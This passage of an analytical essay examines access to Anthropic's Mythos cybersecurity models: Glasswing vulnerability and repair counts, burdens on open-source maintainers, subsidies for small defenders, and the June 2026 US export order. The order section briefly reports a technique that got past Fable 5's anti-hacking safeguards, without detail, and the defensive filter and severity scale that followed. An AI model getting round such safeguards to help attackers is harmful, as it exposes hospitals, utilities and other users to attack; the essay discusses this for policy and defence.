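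Small applicants can now enter the programme more easily. A volunteer maintainer or independent researcher can apply for Defense Access with an identity document. A small testing firm without the usual accreditation can still qualify for the Red Team tier if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers and can show some recent work and public information about its services. But Anthropic also requires secure logins and access keys that expire within a week, which an organisation without technical staff may struggle to set up.

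The published rules also partly address the earlier complaint about depending on a provider's goodwill. Applicants can read the criteria, and anyone Anthropic turns down can apply again after seven days. But Anthropic still judges every application and can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started with a broader group of users. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals, while a limited set of organisations got models with fewer restrictions. In April, OpenAI planned to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, when only about 40 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

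OpenAI gives more freedom to users who prove more about themselves. Those in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model with extra training for security work. Everyone in the programme must still follow rules against data theft, spreading malware and destructive testing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* adds that OpenAI may limit the more permissive models where it can't see how customers use them, for instance when a customer's records are deleted immediately or requests arrive through another company's platform.

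An automated identity check is cheap enough to run on thousands of people, but it doesn't show what they intend. It mainly makes misuse riskier for users, because OpenAI can ban or report them. Anthropic's early method of choosing organisations one by one was safer, but it left out nearly all the people who might have found or fixed vulnerabilities. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools.

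By October the two approaches had become much more alike. Anthropic also accepted individuals and aimed to decide on their applications in two days. Comparing the two programmes' early results would not show which company chose better, because the models were different and OpenAI's programme had a two-month lead.

### 129,000 flaws and 217 repairs

The two figures that dominate debate about Glasswing's results count different things, so comparing them does not show whether the project succeeded. Partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities by 2 November, of which its public ledger listed only 217 as fixed.

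Partners found and verified the 129,000 flaws in their own systems. The figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, with 33 reports in total, and organisations sorted their findings in different ways, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). It doesn't show how many flaws the partners repaired. Outsiders can't check it, since companies rarely publish lists of weaknesses in their private software.

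Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. About 200 organisations had access by June, roughly six times the number of reports, so the estimate would make sense if the partners that did not report found about as much as those that did. They may well have found less, because a partner with thousands of discoveries has more reason to answer a survey than one with a few.

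Anthropic's models reported 37,966 crashes and suspected flaws in open-source code, counted before anyone had checked them. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that tracks these candidates through each stage. The counts below cover findings from November 2025 to 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms have reviewed | 6,376 |
| Firms have confirmed as real | 6,009 |
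| Maintainers have received after a firm's review | 1,862 |
| Maintainers have received without one | 3,225 |
| Maintainers have acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Maintainers have patched (repaired), to Anthropic's knowledge | 629 |

Anthropic's figure comparable with the partners' 129,000 is the roughly 5,500 verified flaws it announced in October from its own scanning since April. No public figure for the partners corresponds to the 629 repairs.

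### Checking VulnCheck's criticism

The best-known critic of the project is Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks software vulnerabilities. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity accepts that AI is good at finding flaws but calls the total of 217 repairs a "staggering failure". By his count, Anthropic added 11,813 candidate flaws between early September and early November, while the number marked as fixed rose by only 15.

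The figure of 217 is correct but probably undercounts repairs. It comes from Anthropic's ledger, which has one entry for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Each entry begins as a digital fingerprint of the flaw's description. Anthropic adds the project's name only after the maintainers have had time to repair the flaw, and outsiders can then use the fingerprint to check that the description hasn't changed.

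The ledger has 4,866 entries marked as disclosed and 217 marked as fixed, a total of 5,083. The dashboard counts nearly the same number of reports to maintainers, 5,087, but it counts 629 repairs. About 400 of the findings that the ledger lists only as disclosed therefore appear to have been repaired already. The most likely reason for the difference is that the ledger is updated more slowly.

The dashboard also shows a different trend. In September, VulnCheck noted that it listed 421 repairs while the ledger listed 202. By November, the dashboard's count had risen by 208 and the ledger's by 15. So repairs were continuing, though still much more slowly than discoveries.

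Garrity's research supports the higher number. He found 442 entries from Anthropic's discoveries in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of known flaws. Entries usually appear around the time a flaw is fixed. But some of the 442 may come from work outside the open-source scanning.

The choice of denominator also matters. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) compares the 217 with all 37,966 candidates, which gives about 0.6%. But most of the candidates never reached maintainers, who can't repair flaws they haven't been told about. Maintainers have repaired about 12% of the 5,087 that did reach them, which is still a low share, and some of the reports had been waiting for months.

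Garrity also points out that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, which he takes as a sign that the flaws weren't very dangerous. But the number would be similar if the project had worked well and defenders had repaired them before attackers could use them, so we can't infer from it how dangerous the flaws were.

Garrity's criticism of duplicates is partly right. The ledger listed two in September and more than 1,600 in November. He thinks other people found and repaired the flaws while Anthropic's reports sat in a queue. However, Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that describes the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own findings, and states that many findings the company had already reported turned out to be duplicates of this kind.

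In early October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything. A month later, after it had removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings, the dashboard showed 3,225. Apparently about a third of the unverified reports were duplicates, and maintainers had to spend time identifying them.

### Forty-five reports for curl

Anthropic's dashboard gives a "true positive rate" of 94.2%, the share of reviewed candidates that outside firms confirmed as real. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, confirmed a much smaller share of the reports Anthropic sent. By early November, Stenberg had assessed, or begun to assess, 34 of the 45 reports. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were real but of low severity, and nine were still undecided, so only 24% of the 25 decided reports were vulnerabilities.

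The difference is too large to be chance, but the two rates measure different things. The firms reviewed only 6,376 candidates and decided whether each was a real bug, and Anthropic counts a bug as real even if it is a duplicate or the maintainer will never fix it. A maintainer asks whether the bug is a security problem for the program's users. Most reports also went to maintainers without the firms' review. The 94.2% is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the reports maintainers receive, and the number of fixes is a better one. Anthropic agrees that patches are a more reliable measure of impact, though it warns that they take a long time to appear.

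One project isn't enough to judge what maintainers generally experience, and others may have received much better reports. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*.

In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, Anthropic said its low count of repairs probably misses some, because maintainers often repair a flaw without announcing it. It also accepted that the low number reflects a real problem, and that Mythos Preview was "adding to an already-overloaded security ecosystem".

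### What limited the total

The evidence suggests that the shortage in open-source software was of people, not access to the model. By 8 October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed about 6,000 by hand. By 2 November it had nearly 9,000 more candidates but had reviewed only about 400 more. Giving the model to another hundred people who look for flaws in other people's code would have lengthened the queue for review.

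Repair was just as slow. Maintainers fixed about 100 of Anthropic's findings a month in the autumn. At that rate, the roughly 4,500 reported findings with no known repair would take almost four years to fix. Some of those aren't real flaws, and some repairs are missing from the count, but even if only a quarter needed work, it would take nearly a year. Attackers could have a comparable model well before then. This is the case in the 1,200-flaw example where r is much smaller than d, and finding flaws faster adds nothing.

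Some organisations, however, can repair the flaws they find. Mozilla could repair Firefox because its own staff maintain the code. Customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a model that was already publicly available. Maintainers of open-source projects had fixed fewer than a third as many in a year of reports from Anthropic. The comparison is rough, because the customers may have chosen easier flaws, but it suggests that the most valuable new users are organisations that own code and employ people to maintain it. Admitting them raises both d and r.

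This weakens the case for a very small group of partners. If Anthropic had admitted more software owners in April, they would mostly have worked through their own lists of flaws, without competing for the six outside firms or the volunteers. However, each new organisation would have raised the chance of misuse or theft. In October, Anthropic judged its safeguards good enough to accept many more, so the delay was probably justified only for as long as those safeguards took to build. Outsiders can't easily tell whether six months was the minimum.

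Finding flaws without repairing them can even reduce the total benefit. Attackers can learn from a published repair where the flaw was, which puts machines that haven't installed it in more danger than before. Anthropic's researchers reported that Mythos Preview could turn recently disclosed flaws into working attacks within hours, according to the Atlantic Council. So the benefit of the head start depends on how quickly maintainers write repairs and how quickly people install them, and the dashboard can't show whether anyone has installed them.

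### Who did the extra work

Anthropic had six security firms check its findings, and its partners checked their own. Much of the remaining work fell to open-source maintainers, who were often volunteers and already short of time. A month before Glasswing began, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) described inboxes full of AI-written reports that lacked details or identified no real error. In May some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

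An unverified report can increase total benefit and still be unfair to the maintainer who receives it, because the maintainer bears the cost of checking it while the program's users get the benefit. If checking a report takes $200 worth of a maintainer's time and 24% of reports are real, as in curl's case so far, then each real flaw costs about $830 to identify. Reports are worth sending if repairing a real flaw is worth more than that to all the program's users combined, after subtracting the cost of the repair. This is almost certainly true for a serious flaw in a program with millions of users, but it may not be for a low-severity flaw.

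OSS Scanner, the free tool that Anthropic launched on 8 October, changes some of this by letting maintainers ask for a scan and sort the results themselves. Garrity objects that this moves the work of checking from Anthropic to the volunteers whom Glasswing had promised to help. The objection is fair, because maintainers who ask for a scan agree to receive the reports but still aren't paid to read them. However, they know the code and can often recognise a false alarm faster than an outside firm, so the total hours spent checking may fall.

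A company that scans a project could pay for the maintainer's time at the same rate it would pay an outside firm. That would spread the same total benefit more fairly, so there is no real trade-off as long as the maintainer has hours to sell. Many don't, because they have other jobs. Anthropic first committed $100 million in credits for the model and $4 million in donations to groups that support open-source security, about 25 times as much for finding flaws as for the people who have to deal with them. Credits can also pay for writing patches, and Anthropic's $35 million fund in August included grants for that, but somebody still has to read each patch before accepting it. When announcing OSS Scanner, Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

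## Paying for defence that small organisations cannot afford

The volunteers who maintain open-source code can at least judge whether a reported flaw is real. Many rural hospitals, town councils and water utilities have nobody who can do this, and they run software written mostly by others. They also lack the money for staff, updates and newer equipment.

### How small organisations fare

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) draws on cases from almost a hundred contributors and covers more than 31,000 security incidents, 7,256 of them at small and medium-sized businesses. Attackers obtained data in 7,152 of those. They got in through a software flaw in 26% of these breaches, stolen login details in 13% and phishing (deceptive messages) in 9%. Healthcare organisations had 1,438 breaches and utilities had 597. The attackers of small businesses all wanted money, whereas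 71% of the breaches at utilities involved espionage.

Ransomware locks a victim's files until somebody pays. According to Smart Industry's *SMBs, manufacturers are the most vulnerable to cyberattacks, Verizon report finds*, 96% of known ransomware victims were small or medium-sized. This figure alone doesn't show that such companies are at greater risk, because nearly all companies are small or medium-sized. If 99 in every 100 were that size and a large company were four times as likely to fall victim, small and medium-sized companies would still make up about 96% of victims.

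Surveys give a better idea of the risk to each company. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) from DSIT, the UK's technology department, found that 42% of micro businesses (fewer than ten staff) and 46% of small ones had noticed a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 69% of large ones. Large companies probably notice more of the attacks on them, so the real gap may be narrower. The median cost of a business's most disruptive breach was £0, although the worst 5% of cases cost micro and small businesses £4,000 or more.

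Small organisations seem to cope worse when an attack is serious. Only 21% of the UK's micro businesses have a formal plan for responding to one, compared with 76% of large businesses. In a survey by the security company Sophos, 34% of organisations with 100 to 250 employees stopped attacks before the criminals could encrypt files or demand money, compared with 46% of those with 3,001 to 5,000. Verizon (2026) examined about 70,000 insurance claims and found that the worst 2.5% of breaches cost small and medium-sized businesses more than 7% of their revenue.

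### Water controllers on the open internet

In late July 2026, attackers began locking American water utilities out of their programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. The utilities had connected these controllers directly to the internet. According to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), the attackers changed the devices' network addresses and set their own passwords. Utilities in at least seven states reported incidents, and some lost water pressure or had flooding. Turan's *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota* (2026) reports that more than 30 community systems were affected in Minnesota alone. Investigators suspected Iranian hackers but had not reached a definite conclusion.

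The remedies were simple and did not require a frontier model. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) told operators to disconnect the controllers from the internet, turn on password protection, replace default passwords and accept remote connections only from known computers. But a utility first has to know that a controller is exposed, and CISA warned that contractors had sometimes installed cellular modems that nobody had recorded.

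Attackers targeted more than 100 exposed water systems in July, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July*. The United States has about 152,000 public water systems, many without proper defences, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. The attacks therefore targeted fewer than one system in a thousand.

### Basic security or a better model

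Security experts interviewed for Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* thought most companies should concentrate on the basics, such as limiting who can see which data and installing updates. Phil Venables, Google Cloud's former security chief, said that a company without access to Mythos could run an ordinary model on its code and still find many flaws. The security company Aisle found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl with a mixture of cheaper models, while Mythos Preview found one. That is a single batch, and several of the experts invest in or work for security companies, but the July water attacks fit their view well.

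Verizon's figures support it too. Organisations of all sizes fully repaired only 26% of the critical flaws that defenders already knew attackers were using, down from 38% the year before, and the median repair took 43 days, up from 32.

An organisation that installs updates after six weeks is following the experts' basic advice, but too slowly if a model can turn a newly published repair into a working attack within hours. To update faster, a clinic with no technical staff needs software that updates itself or a company that does the work, and both cost money.

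Other people have reasons to share that cost. Third parties, such as suppliers, played a part in 48% of the breaches Verizon studied, so a weak supplier can endanger customers who spend a lot on their own security. Only 15% of UK businesses review the risks from their immediate suppliers.

### A game with 100 defenders

How much help would be enough? Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic commitments shape collective cybersecurity under AI inequality*, studied this with evolutionary game theory, which describes how behaviour spreads when people copy whoever does well. Their model has 100 defenders, who choose between strong AI-based protection and weak basic tools, and 100 attackers, who choose whether to attack. From time to time a player compares its own payoff with another player's, and copies the other with probability

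$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\pi_{other} - \pi_{own})}}$$

where π is a payoff and β measures how closely players follow the money. If β is 0 they copy at random, and if it is very large they always copy the better performer.

A defender under attack receives

$$qB - C - (1-q)W$$

where q is the chance of stopping the attack, B the benefit of staying safe, C the cost of the defence and W the loss when an attack succeeds. A defender whom nobody attacks gets B − C. The units are arbitrary.

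| | Weak defence | Strong defence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping an attack | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Benefit of staying safe | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Cost | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Loss from a successful attack | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Defender's payoff under attack | 0.1875 | 0.1654 |
| Defender's payoff without attacks | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Attacker's payoff from attacking | 0.30 | −0.508 |

Weak defence gives a slightly higher payoff whether or not anyone attacks, so defenders drift towards it, and attackers keep attacking because they profit from weak defenders. If every defender chose strong defence, the attackers would give up and each defender would get 0.34 instead of 0.1875. But each defender has to pay for its own strong defence while the deterrent protects them all, which is Hirshleifer's free-rider problem again.

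Bashir and colleagues then made some defenders choose strong defence permanently. In real life these might be government agencies or security companies. Even three of them made strong defence much more common, because others copied them. But the population didn't reliably settle into a state without attacks until nearly everyone was permanently committed to strong defence, because it still cost more.

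When a subsidy covered the committed defenders' whole cost, about six of them were enough. Under attack, the payoff of strong defence is 0.0221 lower than that of weak defence. Each subsidised defender receives 0.41, which raises the average payoff of strong defence by 0.41/100, or 0.0041. Closing the gap therefore takes 0.0221/0.0041, or about 5.4, subsidised defenders, which rounds up to six. Without attacks the gap is only 0.01, so three would be enough.

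### How far to trust the six

The number depends on two payoffs that are almost equal. A small change in the cost of strong defence changes it a great deal:

| Cost of strong defence | Payoff under attack | Subsidised defenders needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 0.1954 | 0 |
| 0.41 | 0.1654 | 6 |
| 0.45 | 0.1254 | 14 |
| 0.50 | 0.0754 | 23 |

Nobody knows the costs and benefits of a real hospital's security this precisely, so a government can't use the model to conclude that it should subsidise 6% of its hospitals.

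The grant also goes to defenders who would have chosen strong defence anyway. It works by making strong defence look profitable to others, who copy it and then pay the full 0.41 themselves. Under attack, they end up with 0.1654 when they could have had 0.1875. An organisation that did the calculation would see that the defender it copied was doing well because of the grant.

Paying each of the 100 defenders 0.0221 for choosing strong defence would be fairer than giving six of them full subsidies. It closes the same gap directly and costs 2.21 in total, compared with 2.46 for the six subsidies. Bashir and colleagues suggest that targeted investment may outperform an even allocation, but nothing in their payoffs supports preferring it. A government might still prefer six large grants because they are much easier to administer than a hundred tiny ones.

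The attackers in the model are unrealistically limited. They never get the AI tool or learn new methods, which Bashir and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Strong defence deters them mainly because the model sets the cost of attacking it at 0.85, against 0.10 for weak defence. If AI brought that cost below about 0.34, attacking strong defenders would be profitable, and the subsidy would no longer stop the attacks. Attackers in the model also can't choose their victims, so they give up once 38 of the 100 defenders are strong, because the average attack then loses money. Real attackers look for the easiest victims, as they did when they searched for exposed water controllers, so the other 62 would stay in danger.

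The welfare figures leave out what the subsidy costs. Defenders' average payoff was 0.264 with no committed defenders, 0.274 with ten, and 0.315 when those ten received the subsidy. The last increase, 0.041, is exactly the amount paid out per defender (10 × 0.41/100), so the subsidy added nothing beyond the money itself. It also hardly changed the attackers' average, which went from −0.190 to −0.191. For their losses to be that large, attackers must still have been attacking strong defenders at least 37% of the time. When attackers' payoffs are included, total welfare fell from 0.275 with no committed defenders to 0.125 with ten subsidised ones. Few people would count a criminal's lost income against a security programme, but even without it, the figures don't show a net gain from the subsidy.

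In the model, spending 2.46 on subsidies could bring a large gain. If six subsidies really moved every defender from weak defence under attack to strong defence without attacks, the defenders' combined payoff would rise from 18.75 to 34, after counting the full cost of strong defence.

To check that their results didn't depend on one set of numbers, Bashir and colleagues also ran 10,000 games with random payoffs, in which attackers always did worse against strong defence than against weak defence.

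| Committed defenders | Share using strong defence | Attack attempts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 39% | 13.4% |
| 6, no subsidy | 81% | 38% | 10.8% |
| 100 | 100% | 36% | 9.1% |
| 6, with subsidy | 99.8% | 36% | 8.8% |

Successful attacks fell by about a third, and more than half of that fall came from the committed defenders before any subsidy. Most defenders chose strong defence even without help, so the trap in the main example is only one of many possible outcomes. The 99.8% is suspiciously high, because six subsidies add only 6% of the cost of strong defence to its average payoff, and the payoff gap is probably wider than that in many random games. Perhaps the simulation removed the cost for every strong defender, which would be a much bigger subsidy.

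### Choose, adapt, deliver

In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) propose spending money on organisations much like those left to learn by example in the model. Both also helped write the earlier report on differential access. Hospitals, utilities and port authorities, which they call "trailing-edge organizations", run vital systems but have long spent too little on security. These organisations got by while skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets, but cheap AI-assisted attacks may end that. Security companies have little incentive to build products for these small and varied customers, and AI developers don't know enough about how a hospital or waterworks operates.

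Their plan, which they compare to the US programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines, has three steps. A government would first choose which organisations to help, based on how many people depend on them, how much damage an attack would do and how long recovery would take. Like the earlier report, the plan favours companies that already protect many customers. Those customers benefit without having to copy anyone, so this is a more dependable way to use a few strong defenders than relying on imitation, as in Bashir's model.

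The second step is to turn general models into tools for particular workplaces. A hospital can't let a program restart machines that patients depend on, so engineers would first test the program on a detailed simulation of the hospital's systems. ARPA-H, a US health research agency, is already putting more than $40 million into such tools through its UPGRADE programme. Governments could also promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, which would give companies a reason to build them.

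For delivery, the last part of their proposal, Ee and Kraprayoon suggest paying engineers to work inside the organisations that need help, perhaps through a national service scheme. I think this is the most important part, because the July attacks would have failed against utilities where somebody had spent a day checking the connections. It is also the hardest to expand, because training engineers takes years, while open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. Ee and Kraprayoon give no budget or estimate of how many attacks the plan would prevent.

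### What is on offer

Much of the new money comes from companies, and the largest amounts are credits for their own products.

| Programme | Value | Who can get it | Help from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Daybreak subsidy | $1 billion in credits | Utilities, state and local governments, small banks, nonprofits, open-source projects | Training and technical support |
| Anthropic's government programme | $15 million in credits | State, local, tribal and territorial governments | Hands-on support and weekly training |
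| Community Cyber Resilience Foundation | $10 million | Up to 500 utilities with annual revenue under $100 million | Installation, continuing support and training |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants recipients to use the credits within six months. This short deadline may favour better-off eligible organisations, because those that already employ engineers can spend credits fastest. OpenAI's smaller first offer, worth up to $1 million, did help some water utilities find and repair faults without shutting down. Anthropic limits smaller governments to $100,000 each but allows more for those that run power, water or transit, according to SC Media's *Anthropic launches $15 million cyber defense program for state and local governments*.

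The third programme comes from Accenture, the security company Dragos and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. Greig (2026) notes in *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* that 97% of US utilities are small enough to qualify. The $10 million works out at about $20,000 for each of the first 500 utilities. Of the three programmes, this is the closest to what Ee and Kraprayoon recommend, since it includes people who install the tools and stay to help.

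Public money is harder to find. In March 2026 Congress was renewing the main federal grant programme for state and local cybersecurity without adding any funds (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Federal Cyber Grants for States Are Authorized but Unfunded, Officials Say*). New York had just set minimum security rules for water systems and paired them with a grant fund and advice from full-time civil servants. In September a member of Congress proposed a $100 million pilot to give infrastructure operators free access to frontier models (Starks, 2026, *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*). A White House project connects South Carolina hospitals with free help from industry (DiMolfetta, 2026, *White House takes Texas water cybersecurity model to rural hospitals*).

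Free help often goes unused. In September 2024, about three months after the White House arranged free and discounted security services for America's roughly 1,800 small and rural hospitals, around 350 were using them, according to Nextgov's *Under a quarter of rural hospitals* (2024). Microsoft's part of the scheme, which included security assessments and staff training, had reached more than 550 hospitals, nearly a third, by March 2025, as CyberExperts' *Rural Hospitals Strengthen Defenses with Microsoft's Cybersecurity Lifeline* reports. Programmes should probably publish how many organisations have fixed a security weakness, as well as how many have signed up.

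### Whom to visit first

Suppose an engineer costs $200,000 a year, including travel, and needs two days to find and disconnect the exposed controllers at one water utility. The engineer can visit 110 utilities in 220 working days, at about $1,800 each. Visiting all 152,000 US water systems would cost about $276 million, a little over a quarter of the face value of OpenAI's credits. Many systems need no visit, so the actual cost would be lower, but a national programme would still need hundreds of engineers and would have to decide which utilities to visit first.

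If an engineer can visit only one of two utilities this week, one serving 50,000 people and the other 500, visiting the larger one would usually bring more total benefit. The smaller one can probably never afford its own engineer, which strengthens its case if the larger one would otherwise do the work itself. But if the risks are equal, the larger one would need a better than 99% chance of doing so before the smaller one came first. Someone who gives priority to the worse off might still choose the smaller one, though this would provide less total protection.

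Equal access and total benefit conflict much less when many utilities share the same fault. The FBI and EPA noticed that several victims had similar network setups from outside contractors, which may have let the attackers repeat their success. A contractor who corrects the standard setup for every customer protects small towns and large ones, so the government could start by phoning the contractors.

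## Access by country: Europe and the June 2026 US export order

In April 2026 the UK's AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, but most European cybersecurity agencies could not. Unlike a small water utility, these agencies had staff who could have used the model. They lacked permission from the US company that developed it, and from June they also needed permission from the US government.

POLITICO interviewed officials at eight national agencies, and only Germany's BSI confirmed it was in talks with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The BSI had learned something about how the model worked but hadn't been able to run it. An agency in that position couldn't check Anthropic's description of the danger or find out which of its country's systems were most at risk, so it had little basis for telling hospitals and power companies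 what to fix first. The British government, by contrast, had already acted on AISI's findings.

AISI published its assessment, which made up for some of this because one good evaluation can serve every country that reads it. AISI found Mythos Preview a big advance on earlier models but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended systems. Portuguese authorities also can't learn from a British report how the model would do against software that only Portuguese hospitals use.

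The Decoder attributes the UK's better position mostly to AISI's technical strength. AISI had £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, and had tested at least 16 models. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff but had struggled to hire, partly because of rigid pay rules. Another reason, according to Laura Caroli, who helped draft the EU's AI Act, was that Anthropic hadn't put the model on the market, so it didn't face the Act's binding obligations.

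### Eighteen days in June

In late May, Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The two sides were still arguing over the terms on 9 June, when Anthropic released a new model in two versions: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for the general public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing.

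On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both versions for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review (2026). Export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so an American bank could have broken them by letting an engineer from India use Fable 5.

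Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so it switched off both models for everyone that day, including Americans.

The order didn't cover the older Mythos Preview. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos confirmed they still had it. ENISA, which had been slower to agree terms, lost its promised place. Access to a Mythos model therefore depended largely on when an organization had joined, which is a poor guide to who needed it most.

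On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Glasswing partners abroad waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still working with the government on who else could have it.

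### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The government had learned of a way around some of the safeguards that keep Fable 5 from helping with hacking. Its letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Lutnick also said officials had worked closely with the company to analyse and approve Fable 5, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

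The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. If the safeguards had a large hole, anyone with a Claude account might have reached those abilities. Three days after the launch, officials couldn't be sure how large the hole was, and they didn't have to accept Anthropic's assessment of its own product. They could also reverse a cutoff of access after two weeks, unlike an attack on a power grid.

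Anthropic mainly objected that the hole in the model's safeguards was small. It tested other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could do the same things without any bypass. It also argued that no company can make safeguards perfect, so a general rule of recalling models over one narrow failure would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a process set by law, with clear rules and technical evidence. At first, officials had given it only verbal evidence.

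The evidence supports the technical objection fairly well. The government lifted the controls after a narrow repair, and according to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. However, most of this evidence comes from a company that was losing business. Much of it also dates from after 12 June, so it doesn't show that officials were unreasonable to worry on the first day.

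The bypass also doesn't explain why the government included Mythos 5 in the order. Mythos 5's users were vetted organisations that already had the model with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave them almost nothing new. The government may have had other reasons, such as a fear that foreign partners would let the model leak, but it didn't publish them.

To reopen access, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which inconveniences honest customers everywhere. Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

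Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also began to draft a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. They propose to score how much the bypass adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The first score corresponds to the harm H in the break-even rule for misuse. If Anthropic's tests are right, the June bypass would have scored very low on it. A shared scale might have shortened the dispute if someone other than the model's developer had done the scoring.

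### Open to all, to some or to nobody

Suppose ten customers use the two versions. Two vetted US organisations gain 10 each from Mythos 5, while three other US customers and five customers abroad gain 4 each from Fable 5. The table compares the arrangements in force in June and leaves out the older preview model. The last column gives Atkinson's measure of inequality with a = 1/2.

| Who had access | Closest dates | Vetted US organisations (2) | Other Americans (3) | Customers abroad (5) | Total | Inequality |
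|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 9–12 June, and from 1 July | 10 each | 4 each | 4 each | 52 | 0.04 |
| Trusted US organisations | 26–30 June | 10 each | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Nobody | 12–26 June | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

Closing the models to everyone gives the most equal result, since no customer has more access than any other. But this is levelling down, and it makes customers better off only if it protects them from harm.

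Let D be the expected harm from attacks that are possible only with open access to these models, and assume that the vetted organisations cause none. The total is then 52 − D if all customers have access, 20 if only trusted US organisations do, and 0 if nobody does. If D is zero, as Anthropic's tests suggest for this bypass, closing the models makes every customer worse off.

If D is 60 and falls equally on the ten customers, each loses 6. Under open access, the two vetted organisations end up at 4 and the other eight at −2, for a total of −8. Closing the models to everyone makes those eight safer and better off. Giving access only to the vetted organisations is better still, because the total is 20 and nobody falls below zero. Closing the models to everyone would be best only if the vetted organisations might cause more than 20 of harm, for instance by letting thieves copy the model, and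 open access would cause more than 52.

A serious security concern would therefore have justified something like the 26 June arrangement from the start. Officials may have needed two weeks to decide whom they trusted, but Anthropic had already vetted the Glasswing partners.

In the same example, a rule based on nationality can reduce both total benefit and equality. Suppose two of the five customers abroad are a cybersecurity agency and a power company that would pass the same checks as the Americans and gain 10 each from Mythos 5. Adding them to the trusted group doubles the total benefit to 40 and reduces inequality from 0.80 to 0.60. Equal access and total benefit conflict here only if each of them would add more than 10 of expected harm.

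Nobody has published an estimate of D for the real case, but its order of magnitude can be worked out. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million of them each lost ten cents' worth of use a day, the 18 days cost $180 million. A 1% chance of preventing an attack would be worth that only if the attack would have done at least $18 billion of damage. Ten cents may be too high, because Anthropic's other models stayed available.

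### Europe's access by the autumn

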